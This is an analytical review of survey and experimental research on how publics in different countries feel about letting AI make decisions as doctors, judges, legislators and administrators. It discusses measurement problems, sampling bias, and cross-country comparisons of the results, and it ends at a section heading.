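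Even an accurate ranking can mislead readers into thinking that most people in one country think differently from most people in another. Yankouskaya and colleagues published figures that can be used to calculate how much of the variation in willingness to delegate comes from differences between countries.

Their model divides the variation not explained by personal traits and roles into three parts. The first is the difference between countries, which has a variance of 0.54. The second is the difference between people in the same country, some of whom are more willing than others across all four roles. The third is the remaining variation in each person's answers from role to role, such as accepting an AI teacher but not an AI doctor. In a logistic model, this third part has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29.

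Yankouskaya and colleagues also report an adjusted intraclass correlation of 0.52. This means that countries and people together account for 52% of the unexplained variation, and the remainder for 48%. If 3.29 is 48% of the total, then:

total unexplained variance = 3.29 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 6.85

country share = 0.54 ÷ 6.85 ≈ 0.08

About 8% of the unexplained variation lies between countries and about 44% between people in the same country. Using different questions and countries, Bautista and colleagues similarly found that only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes was between countries.

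Countries account for little of the variation in people's answers, even though the highest and lowest differ by nearly 30 percentage points after adjustment. For example, if 35% of people in one country would accept an AI doctor and 65% would in another country of equal size, half would accept overall. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share who say yes times the share who say no, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country is 0.15 from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.15² = 0.0225, which is only 9% of the total.

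In this example, knowing where people live would help only slightly in predicting their answers. Someone who guessed "no" for everyone in the first country and "yes" for everyone in the second would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. But the majority answer differs between the two countries, so governments that follow majority opinion would adopt different policies.

The same calculation can be applied to the unadjusted answers about AI doctors. Average willingness was 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 12 points between countries. Differences between countries therefore account for 0.12² ÷ (0.453 × 0.547), or about 6%, of the variation in people's answers, even though the most and least willing countries are 46 points apart. The share is about 11% for the mental-health adviser, because countries differed more on that role.

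The relevant figure depends on the decision. The gap between national majorities is useful to a diplomat who wants to know whether a parliament would ratify a rule. But a patient's nationality is a poor guide to whether she will accept an AI diagnosis, so a hospital would do better to ask her.

### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

Comparing countries also requires measurement invariance, which means that a question or scale measures the same thing in the same way in each country. Statisticians usually test for it in steps. They first check that the same questions belong together in every country, so that people who accept an AI doctor also tend to accept an AI teacher. Then they check that a given increase in underlying willingness changes the answer to each question by the same amount in every country. The strictest test is whether two equally willing people would give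 the same answers regardless of where they live. Ranking countries by their averages requires passing this strictest test, but studying whether trust in online information goes with willingness in each country does not.

If the word "companion" suggests an office assistant in one language and a romantic partner in another, two equally willing people may give different answers, and the translation will make one country look more reluctant. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could have understood the word in either a practical or an intimate sense.

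Yankouskaya and colleagues found that a single willingness underlies all four answers, but their model pooled all 35 countries, so it doesn't show that the answers are comparable between countries. Such a model can fit well even if people in one country agree more readily than equally willing people in another. The survey's three questions on loneliness also show signs of uneven measurement. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions go together, ranged from 0.65 to 0.89 across countries for these questions. Adjusting for loneliness therefore worked better in some countries than in others. Yankouskaya and colleagues write that the survey's design and weighting "were not aligned with cross-national inference", and they recommend adding standard scenarios to make countries easier to compare.

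Both they and Dong and colleagues had the questions translated into each language and then back. This catches outright mistakes, but a correct translation can still have different associations from the original. Some of the jobs also differ between countries. Dong and colleagues described a religious worker as someone "trained to perform sacred rituals and religious duties", which might bring to mind a parish priest in Italy and an imam in Turkey. People asked about an AI judge may compare it with the human judges they know, who are more honest in some places than in others.

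Gallup tried to find such problems before starting its survey of more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho describe how local interviewers went through draft questions with the 48 test participants in November and December 2025 to learn how they understood each question, what they recalled and how they arrived at an answer. This method, called cognitive interviewing, can reveal misunderstandings that remain even when the translation is correct. For example, the answer "daily" had combined people who use AI once a day with people who use it many times a day. The two groups felt quite differently about AI use, so Gallup added options to separate them.

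The interviews also suggested that people who have never used AI can give reasoned opinions about it. One non-user in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Gallup decided to include people who know of AI but don't use it, and to keep checking how well they understand the questions.

Some of Gallup's solutions involve trade-offs. Its definition of AI names different tools in different countries, so everyone hears about something familiar, but opinions of a particular product may influence the answers. Gallup also asks about each feeling in a separate yes-or-no question, which captures mixed feelings but lets people who habitually say yes agree that they are happy, sad and worried. Comparing positive with negative feelings within one country reduces that problem, because yes-saying raises both. Chalfant's report that positive feelings were more common than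 negative ones in 34 of 37 countries is therefore safer to rely on than a ranking of those countries by worry.

Four countries are too few to test a survey of 140 countries thoroughly. Lau and Nugroho leave open whether the definition of AI will produce comparable answers everywhere.

### Who answers, and how pollsters reach them

Yankouskaya and colleagues warn that online surveys often include too many urban, educated and digitally skilled people, which may have inflated the measured willingness to delegate. Weighting the answers by age and sex only partly corrects this. A 60-year-old farmer who belongs to an online panel is probably not much like one who has never been online. The distortion is likely to be greatest in poorer countries, where panel members are a smaller and less typical part of the population.

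The way a survey recruits respondents could substantially change a country's ranking, as Pew's data show. In *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), Poushter, Fagan and Corichi report that people who are online less often are more concerned about AI in many countries, as are less educated people in about half of them. The gap was particularly large in Greece, where 20% of people who are online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of everyone else. Overall, 47% of people there were mainly concerned, the fifth-highest figure of the 25 countries. If Pew had questioned only the near-constant users in Greece, it would have ranked as the third least concerned country. This is an extreme example, since no panel is quite that selective.

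Panel bias doesn't explain the high fear Dong and colleagues found in India, though. If panel members are more comfortable with AI than other people, their answers should understate fear there.

Some surveys also recruit people differently from country to country. Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries for a Google poll (*Our Life With AI 2025 Topline*, 2026). The American respondents came from KnowledgePanel, whose members Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses at random. In the other 20 countries, including India and Nigeria, Ipsos used ordinary online panels and "river sampling", which invites people to take a survey while they browse the web. Any difference between the United States and Nigeria in that poll therefore partly reflects how respondents were recruited.

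Pew avoids these opt-in samples, but it too uses different methods in richer and poorer countries. In 2025 it telephoned people in 13 countries, all high-income, and interviewed people in person in 10, of which only Israel was high-income. People may be less willing to express concern in person than by phone. If so, the survey would understate concern in poorer countries. The effect doesn't seem overwhelming, because 48% of people in Brazil told an interviewer in person that they were mainly concerned.

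### Answers people may not feel free to give

Preference falsification means stating a view one does not hold because one's real view seems risky or unwelcome. It may affect surveys about AI, even if AI seems a safer subject than elections or protests. Yankouskaya and colleagues point out that China, India and the Gulf states often present AI as a means of national progress. Where criticising the government is dangerous, people who doubt that a pollster will keep their answers private may prefer not to object to one of the government's flagship projects.

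Researchers can look for hidden opinions with a list experiment. They randomly divide respondents into two groups and give one group a list of three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle". The other group gets the same three plus a sensitive one, perhaps "I would object if the government let AI decide court cases". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, so no one can tell who agreed with the sensitive one. If the average is 1.5 in the first group and 1.8 in the second, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 15% agree when asked directly, roughly half of the objectors are hiding their view.

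Political scientists have used list experiments to study support for the governments of Russia and China. The method needs large samples because counting harmless statements adds a lot of noise. With a sample of 500, as Dong and colleagues had in each country, the margin of error would be around 16 percentage points, compared with about 4 for a direct question. A list experiment about AI would need several thousand people in each country to detect a moderate amount of falsification.

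Yankouskaya and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both asked direct questions, so neither survey can rule out that respondents concealed their views. But Dong and colleagues also asked respondents how afraid most other people in their country were. If Chinese respondents were hiding their own fear but describing other people's honestly, their guesses should have been well above the average fear that people in China reported for themselves. Only 51% of the guesses were above that average, the lowest share of any country, while the equivalent share in Nigeria was 64%. This is weak, indirect evidence against concealment, because people mostly based their guesses on their own answers, and someone who won't admit to fear may not attribute it to neighbours either.

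Saudi Arabia's results are also hard to explain only by respondents hiding their views. Saudi respondents reported some of the highest levels of fear in the survey, and people who wanted to sound loyal to a national AI programme would have little reason to do that.

### Which differences survive

The large differences between countries in willingness to delegate would probably remain even if yes-saying were common. If people in the most open country (71.3% for the AI doctor) had the same opinions as those in the least open (25.6%), about 61% of people in the most open country would have to be agreeing with every statement. If one in five did, as in the invented country B, the most open country's true figure would be about 64%, still more than 38 points above the least open country's.

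Country rankings of fear are more fragile. The standard deviation between countries was only about 4 to 6 points, depending on the job, so if people in one country tended to choose numbers five points higher, it could move past many others. The order of jobs within each country is much more reliable, because someone who chooses high numbers does so for judges and journalists alike. The finding that people everywhere fear AI judges more than most other uses is therefore better supported than the finding that Indians fear them more than Germans do.

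Subtracting the share of people who are mainly excited from the share who are mainly concerned tests whether a preference for middle answers distorts Pew's ranking. The same six countries remain the most concerned (the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil, Greece and Canada), and the same five remain the least concerned (South Korea, India, Israel, Nigeria and Turkey). Positions in between are less stable. Sweden is slightly more concerned than Germany and Japan on Pew's own measure but less concerned after the subtraction, because a larger share of Swedes are mainly excited.

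Richer countries tend to be more wary of AI, even in surveys with different weaknesses. The Melbourne survey used online samples, but Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* finds the same tendency in Pew's 2025 data, which came mostly from telephone and face-to-face interviews. Online panels may exaggerate the difference, but they can't have created it in surveys that don't use them. There are exceptions, since Brazil is among the most concerned countries and South Korea and Israel are among the least.

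The United States has one of the most reliable rankings of any country. Its public is near the negative end of the ranking whether people give a number from 0 to 100, choose one answer to a Pew question, or answer Gallup's separate yes-or-no questions.

Response style probably doesn't explain why China ranks among the more willing countries, because its respondents also reported little fear. However, no one has checked China's ranking with a list experiment. India's ranking is much less certain, because a habit of agreeing and choosing high numbers could explain some of both the willingness and the fear its respondents reported.

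## What a study of one country can show

Most researchers who study how people react to AI decisions have studied only one country, which avoids the problems of comparing several. It was usually the United States or a country in Western Europe, and the researchers often reported their findings as facts about "people" or "humans". Some of those findings probably hold elsewhere, but whether one does depends a good deal on what kind of finding it is.

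### Who takes part in the research

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) covers 39 studies of whether people consider algorithmic decisions fair. Twenty-three took place in the United States, five in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands or Germany, and one each in South Korea and China. Four studies covered several countries, and five didn't report where their participants lived.

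The imbalance is smaller in a broader collection that includes opinion polls. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Of these, 28.3% present research on the United States, 8.4% on China and 5.6% on India, and only 10.4% compare several countries. Research on robots has a similar imbalance. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviews 827 studies from the field's main conference and finds that participants came mostly from rich, Western populations.

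A narrow sample does little harm if researchers limit their conclusions to the people they studied. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) checked whether researchers did this in 206 studies of how people respond when an AI system explains its decisions. Nearly half of the papers didn't give participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 87 had only Western participants, and 63 of those 87 contained at least one conclusion about people in general, such as "humans often fail to trust an AI when they should". Five of the nine papers with only non-Western participants did too. The test was strict, since one unqualified sentence was enough to count against a paper.

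Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) make the general case against this habit in *The Weirdest People in the World?*. They cite a count showing that 96% of participants in studies published in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 came from Western industrialised countries, which had 12% of the world's population. They call these societies WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic. When they compared results across populations on subjects from visual illusions to fairness, WEIRD participants were often at one extreme.

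Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to share much of their basic psychology, but they argue that testing one unusual group cannot show which findings are shared. They think it is reasonably safe to generalise from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that populations vary little on the matter in question, or if the sample comes from near the middle of the human range.

Western samples don't seem to meet the second condition on trust in AI. *WEIRD institutions and consumers' perceptions of artificial intelligence in 31 countries* reports that willingness to trust AI applications tends to be lower in countries with higher incomes and more education. Trust in an American or Swiss sample is therefore likely to be near the low end of the international range.

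### A finding that did not travel

In 2021 a team led by Jurgis Karpus published a paper subtitled "Humans are keen to exploit benevolent AI", whose participants were all in the United States. The team then repeated the experiment in Japan. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares 600 Japanese participants with the original 604 Americans.

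About two-thirds of the participants played a Trust game. The first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. If the second player cooperates, both get 70 points. If the second player defects, the second player gets 100 points and the first gets nothing. The points were worth real money, so in Japan a second player earned 200 yen for defecting and 140 yen for cooperating.

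The remaining participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain by defecting when the other cooperates.

Each participant played one game once, against either a person or an AI agent, and knew which. Karpus and colleagues set the AI agent to cooperate as often as people in the same role had. The table shows the share of participants who cooperated.

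| Participant's role | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player, Trust game | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Second player, Trust game | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The second player in the Trust game provides the clearest test, because that player already knows the partner has cooperated. Three-quarters of Americans repaid a person's trust, but only a third repaid an AI agent's. The odds of repaying trust therefore fell by 83%, from 3 to 1 with a person to about 0.5 to 1 with an AI agent. In Japan the odds fell by 35%, from about 1.9 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. A difference this large between the two countries is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

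Karpus and colleagues write in their abstract that exploitation of AI agents is "absent in Japan", which is more than their data can establish. Japanese second players cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, by 10 percentage points, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about two-thirds in the odds of cooperating to a rise of about a quarter. By the team's own calculation, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed in the two games combined. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they couldn't rule out that the two countries were the same. The data better support the conclusion that Japanese participants exploited AI agents less than Americans did, at least in the Trust game.

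Another result from the same experiment did hold in both countries. A first player who cooperates lets the partner decide what both players earn, which is the closest the game comes to delegation. Americans and Japanese were about equally willing to let an AI agent decide (78% and 79%). Japanese respondents were among the least willing to trust AI in an earlier 17-country survey, and someone who knew only that would probably have expected a gap.

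Guilt may explain part of the difference in exploitation. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a person (1.5), while Japanese participants felt about the same in both cases. Participants gave these ratings after making their choice, so the ratings can't show that guilt restrained anyone. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that Japanese participants may have been more inclined to imagine a person who would benefit from the AI agent's points, though nobody benefited from them.

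That would fit Baumard and Sperber's warning, in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?* (2010), that people in different societies may play economic games differently because they understand the situation differently, without any deep difference in psychology. If so, telling American players that the AI agent's winnings went to a real person might close much of the gap. Either way, a company planning to run driverless taxis in Tokyo could not have learned from the American experiment how other road users would treat the taxis.

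The Moral Machine experiment is an earlier example from machine ethics. Starting in 2016, people from more than 200 countries and territories used its website to choose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that people in most places tended to save more lives rather than fewer, humans rather than animals, and the young rather than the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries that included Japan. A study of Americans alone would have found all three preferences but would not have shown that the one about age was less widely shared.

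### What the Swiss survey could isolate

Studying only one country is an advantage when the question is about change. If Swiss answers differ between two years, Swiss law, hospitals and habits in answering surveys are unlikely to be the reason, because they barely change in that time. Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, and put the same questions to 1,488 other people in July and August 2023. They weighted both samples to match the Swiss population on age, gender, language region, education and political orientation.

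The seven decisions were detecting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants for interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. Averaged over all seven, the share of answers calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. Average acceptance fell significantly in four or five of the seven decisions (the paper gives both figures). People also wanted more human control:

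| Best way to decide, average of seven decisions | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a human | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI, with a human who always checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Few people supported full automation to begin with, so that support could not fall much. More than half of the increase in "only a human" corresponds to a fall in support for AI decisions that a human checks, which many companies would like to sell. Different people answered in each year, so the table can't show who changed their minds.

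The survey also can't prove that ChatGPT was the cause. Swiss news coverage of AI grew rapidly in the same period, and Baumann and colleagues think reports of invented facts and biased answers probably made people more sceptical. Although respondents read the same definition of AI, by 2023 they may also have pictured something different, perhaps a chatbot. Still, the change coincided with a jump in American concern about AI that Pew recorded between 2022 and 2023, so it probably wasn't limited to Switzerland.

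A change of 7.5 points in 17 months is large enough that surveys taken at different times could show a difference between countries where none exists. If one team had surveyed the Swiss in early 2022 and another had put the same question to Austrians in mid-2023, Austrians could have appeared much more attached to human decisions even if the two publics had always agreed.

Differences inside Switzerland changed even faster. In early 2022, French and German speakers were almost equally accepting of AI diagnosis, averaging 2.75 and 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. By mid-2023, the French speakers' average had fallen to 2.33 and the German speakers' only to 2.63. The share of French speakers who wanted only a human to decide whether to end a patient's therapy rose from 30% to 56%, while the share of German speakers rose from 28% to 32%. French speakers are a minority of the sample, so their figures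 are less precise, but the resulting gap of about 25 points is as large as many gaps between countries. The two groups live under the same federal government and health insurance law, but they read different newspapers, which Baumann and colleagues suspect is part of the explanation.

Changes in opinion also varied by education. Among people with the least education, the share who wanted only humans to diagnose patients rose from 17.6% to 30.9%, while university graduates' acceptance of AI diagnosis hardly changed. A national average for Switzerland therefore combines groups whose views were diverging.

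### Levels, effects and rankings

A researcher who extends a result from one country to others may be claiming that the level of support is similar elsewhere, that an experimental change would have the same effect there, or that people there would rank the uses of AI in the same order.

The claim about levels of acceptance has the least support. Acceptance of an AI doctor varied widely across the 35 countries that Yankouskaya and colleagues studied, and the Swiss results show that a measurement of even one country's level can be out of date within two years.

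Effects are harder to judge, because few researchers have run the same experiment in many countries. Some evidence comes from a meta-analysis, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), that pooled the results of 163 studies of whether people prefer AI or humans for 93 kinds of decision. People tended to prefer AI only where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, as in detecting fraud. The preference for AI was stronger in countries with lower unemployment, so the size of the effect seems to depend partly on where researchers measure it.

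The supplement to that meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, shows how much results vary even among similar tasks. It measures preferences with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For tasks where AI seemed capable and personal treatment unnecessary, the average was 0.20 in favour of AI, but 80% of new studies would be expected to fall between 0.66 in favour of AI and 0.26 in favour of humans. A single experiment on such a task could therefore easily find a preference for humans, even though the average favours AI.

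Trends over time may not generalise either. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants, found an average aversion to AI of 0.21, which had almost disappeared in the most recent years. This seems to contradict the Swiss survey. The most likely reason is that shoppers reacting to an AI product have different things at stake from citizens judging an AI decision about parole, but the studies also drew on different populations.

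Testing effects properly in several countries takes very large samples. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) divided 400 people in each of six countries, including India, Egypt and Brazil, among four versions of an AI system. A more humanlike design made people see the system as more human, but the results for trust and engagement diverged. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.40 or more within a country. It would usually have missed an effect of 0.21, the average in the consumer experiments.

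Rankings of uses have the best support of the three. Prisoner release, ending therapy and hiring were the least accepted uses in Switzerland in both years, even though overall acceptance fell. Dong and colleagues found that AI judges were among the two most feared of six AI occupations in all 20 countries they studied. This comes closest to meeting Henrich and colleagues' first condition, since researchers have looked in many places and found little variation. The agreement is mainly about the extremes. For example, medicine was among the least accepted fields for AI in earlier reviews, but the Swiss were more willing to accept an AI diagnosis than AI hiring.

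Countries can rank AI roles in the same order and still differ on whether most people would accept a particular role. In the 35-country survey, the AI doctor was the least popular role on average, but in some countries most people would accept one.

A Swiss negotiator who has only the Swiss survey could reasonably guess that people abroad would also care more about human control over prisoner release than over fake news. But if she assumed that they wanted as much human control as the Swiss do, she would expect other governments to accept a strict rule on diagnosis without political difficulty, and might offer nothing in return. A Saudi negotiator who took his own public as typical would be surprised when European governments insisted on a human decision that few Saudis had asked for. Either negotiator might also propose a compromise in which AI decides and a person checks, because human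 oversight reassured Americans in an experiment. That experiment doesn't show whether oversight would reassure Indians or Brazilians.

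## Whether people would let AI govern or judge

When officials let AI decide on housing benefits or parole, they impose it on people who would have refused as well as on those who would have agreed. A patient who distrusts an AI doctor can usually ask for a human one or try another clinic, but a benefit claimant cannot take her claim to a different government, and a prisoner cannot choose who decides on his parole. Survey answers about letting AI govern or judge are also harder to interpret, because they may depend on what people think of politicians and courts as well as of AI.

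*Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) describes three reasons why citizens might reject policy made by an algorithm: they feel they had no say in which data and criteria it used, they don't understand how it works, or they doubt that its decisions are any better. More accurate AI addresses only the last reason. The first seems to matter a lot to Europeans. In *European Tech Insights 2024*, a survey of 3,006 adults in ten countries by Spain's IE University, 86.5% wanted governments to get citizens' approval before using AI for services such as welfare, visas and parole. About 61% were not aware of their government using AI in public services.

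### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

In January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out, IE University surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States for *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021). It asked how they would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians in your country" and giving the seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Support was 51% in Europe and 75% in China, while 60% of respondents in the United States and 69% in the United Kingdom were opposed.

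IE University's press release headline, "1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots", overstated what people had agreed to. The question covered an unspecified number of seats, so humans might have kept most of them. It also combined at least four ideas: having fewer politicians, letting AI vote on laws, giving it personal data, and a promise that it would serve the respondent's interests. Someone could agree mainly to have fewer politicians, or refuse only to keep their data private. The promise also removed an obvious objection, that a real algorithm might serve someone else's interests.

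The national samples were small, at about 252 people each. If they had been random samples, the margin of error for a result near 50% would have been:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 252) ≈ 0.062, or about 6 percentage points

On that basis, clear majorities were in favour in China, Spain and Italy, and against in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the other six countries, the true majority could have been on either side. Two countries would need to differ by about 9 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. These margins are minimums because the respondents came from online panels.

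The European figure of 51% matches a plain average of the nine countries, in which Estonia counts as much as Germany. Weighting the countries by population lowers it to about 50%. So Europeans in the survey were evenly split, and the data can't show that a majority wanted the change.

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019) asked people what they thought of letting AI make important decisions about running the country. The 2024 edition asked people to imagine an app that suggests candidates based on their political opinions, and to say whether they would trust it to vote for them.

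| Country | Let AI make important national decisions (2019) | Give some parliamentary seats to an algorithm (2021) | Trust an AI app to vote for me (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Not surveyed | 75% | Not surveyed |
| Spain | 26% | 66% | 10.5% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% | 16.4% |
| Estonia | Not surveyed | 56% | 22.0% |
| Poland | Not surveyed | 55% | 33.1% |
| France | 25% | 52% | 13.4% |
| Sweden | Not surveyed | 47% | 26.1% |
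| Germany | 31% | 46% | 21.0% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% | 30.2% |
| United States | Not surveyed | 40% | Not surveyed |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% | 7.0% |

Spain had the highest support in Europe in 2021 but nearly the lowest in 2024. The Netherlands ranked first of eight countries in 2019, eighth of nine European countries in 2021, and third of ten in 2024. Opinion may have changed between surveys, and the 2019 respondents came from a different panel company, but a 40-point rise in Spain in two years followed by a steep fall is hard to believe.

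A more likely reason is that only the 2021 question offered people fewer politicians. That idea was already popular in Italy without any AI. In September 2020, four months before the survey, about 70% of Italian voters approved a constitutional amendment that cut the number of parliamentarians from 945 to 600. Some of the Italians who favoured giving seats to an algorithm may have simply wanted fewer parliamentarians.

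China's 75% is hard to compare with the European figures, because Chinese citizens do not directly elect their national legislators and would lose less by the exchange. Support in China was also fairly mild, with only 15% of respondents strongly in favour, compared with 34% in Spain.

### Helping legislators or replacing them

Parliaments have begun to try AI as an adviser. In 2021 the Finnish parliament held an experimental hearing with GPT-3, an early language model, as an expert witness. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) distinguishes this kind of help from letting AI make the decision. In November 2024, online panels in the United Kingdom and Japan rated their support for each use of AI from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). The table gives the average ratings for the 990 British and 2,117 Japanese respondents who answered every question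 in the analysis.

| Use of AI in politics | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Even AI assistance scored below the middle of the scale in both countries. Almost half of the British respondents did not support it at all, and nearly four in five gave the lowest score to AI making decisions in place of politicians. The two publics differed by 0.36 points on assistance and 0.81 points on replacement, so asking only about assistance would have missed more than half of the difference.

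Japanese respondents tended to choose middle answers in Pew's results, and the same tendency here may make them look less hostile to AI legislators than they are and shrink the gap between their two averages. Pickering and colleagues also dropped people who skipped a question or answered "Don't know", which removed a quarter of the British sample and nearly a fifth of the Japanese one. But respondents in both countries preferred assistance to replacement, and that finding doesn't depend on comparing the countries.

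Younger people and men were generally more favourable in both countries. British graduates were more supportive than other Britons of AI that helps MPs, but less supportive of AI that decides for them. Japanese graduates were also less willing than other Japanese people to let AI decide, but held similar views on assistance. Graduates may see more clearly than others what they would be giving up, though the survey can't confirm this. In 2019, IE University found that graduates in the eight countries it surveyed were at least as willing as non-graduates to leave policy decisions to AI, so the pattern may be new or may depend on the question.

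In the United Kingdom, people on the political right were somewhat more supportive of both uses. Pickering and colleagues' regressions show no significant effect of ideology in Japan, although they suggest in their discussion that the left is more supportive there.

Public attitudes don't reliably predict what a parliament does. The Japanese respondents were more open to AI than those in the other country, yet Japan's parliament until recently banned even tablets from its chamber and was the only G7 parliament that did not allow online deliberations during the pandemic.

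### Benefits, visas and parole

Many people already depend on administrative decisions that software could take over. In 2021 IE University asked whether people would rather have a human or AI make several such decisions. Thirty percent of Europeans chose AI to approve their welfare payments and about a third chose it to approve a work visa, but at most a fifth chose it for a bail ruling. The question's introduction favoured AI by mentioning "accuracy often surpassing humans", so these shares are probably somewhat too high.

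A survey that makes people choose between a human and AI cannot show how many want both. The 2024 survey offered a middle option, AI with some human supervision, which is close to the third level of the Swiss scale.

| Decision | AI, fully automatic | AI with some human supervision | Against using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting jobseekers with openings | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Optimising city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
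| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Setting welfare eligibility and amounts | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Assessing immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Deciding eligibility for parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

Opposition is higher for decisions that more directly affect a person's liberty, which fits the fear of AI judges that Dong and colleagues found in all 20 countries they studied. For each of the six decisions, roughly 70% to 80% of those who favoured using AI wanted a human to supervise it.

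The ten countries disagreed a good deal about whether AI should decide at all. About 80% of Britons opposed using it for parole decisions, compared with 44% of people in Romania, the only country with a majority in favour. But full automation had little support in any of the countries, with at most 13% of people wanting it for parole and 23% for welfare.

The wording of a human control requirement therefore matters a great deal for European negotiators. A rule that a person must supervise AI decisions on parole would go against the wishes of only a small minority in each of these countries. A rule that only humans may decide would please most Britons but go against the wishes of most Romanians. Even the supervision rule might hide some disagreement, because "some human supervision" is as vague as the third level of the Swiss scale.

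People seem to care about how AI is supervised when they hear the details. Pickering and colleagues describe a 2023 British experiment in which Horvath and colleagues varied the features of AI-based public services. Support was higher when a service was accurate, transparent and open to appeal, and lower when private companies were involved or it was unclear who would share the data. Like other single-country experiments, this one can suggest what a treaty might require but not how popular the requirement would be elsewhere.

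### A global sample of 1,100 people

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asks about AI and democracy in far more countries. In its Global Dialogues, participants answer questions online, then read and vote on one another's ideas. In the ninth round, with 1,103 participants from 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives.

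Few people wanted AI to decide for them. When the organisers asked how participants would most like their community to make decisions, 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, 8.4% chose a human who decides for them, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues so that they can decide themselves. Even if everyone in that 3.7% thought AI would decide better than politicians, about nine in ten of the people who thought so did not choose to let it decide. Most participants also ruled out letting AI set sentences or laws. When asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% still said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

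The sample is much too small to break these results down by country. It averages 16 people per country, which gives a margin of error of about 25 points even for a random sample. Two countries with samples of that size would have to differ by about 35 points to rule out chance, as large as the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom on parliamentary seats.

The recruitment method makes the problem worse. Prolific, the company that recruits the participants, says the quotas apply to regions of the world, not to countries. Southeast Asia has about 8.5% of the world's population, so it should supply about 94 of the 1,103 participants, from any of its countries. In regions where participants are hard to find, Prolific gives places to whoever comes first, so one country could fill most of a region's quota in one round and a different country could do so in the next.

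Participants in the Global Dialogues are also mostly urban and young, with 67% under 35. In IE University's 2024 survey, 34.8% of Europeans aged 18 to 24 would trust an AI app to vote for them, compared with 8.8% of those aged 65 or over. The Global Dialogues therefore probably overstate the world's openness to AI in politics. The organisers write that the ninth round is "not a nationally representative opinion poll", although the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes the participants as "a representative sample of the globe".

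Some sources give a much higher figure, 58%, but they disagree about what it measures. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports it as the share of participants who thought AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives, while the Index reports it as the share who trust chatbots more than their representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in an earlier round, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, 28% trusted elected officials to do so, and 38% thought AI could make better decisions. The 58% therefore seems to come from the question about trust, and 37% or 38% is the better figure for decisions.

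That share doesn't seem to be growing quickly. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly with each round between March and August 2025. But the 36.6% in the ninth round is no higher than the 38% in the earlier round. With about 1,000 participants, a change of one or two points could easily be chance.

### Confidence in AI or anger at politicians

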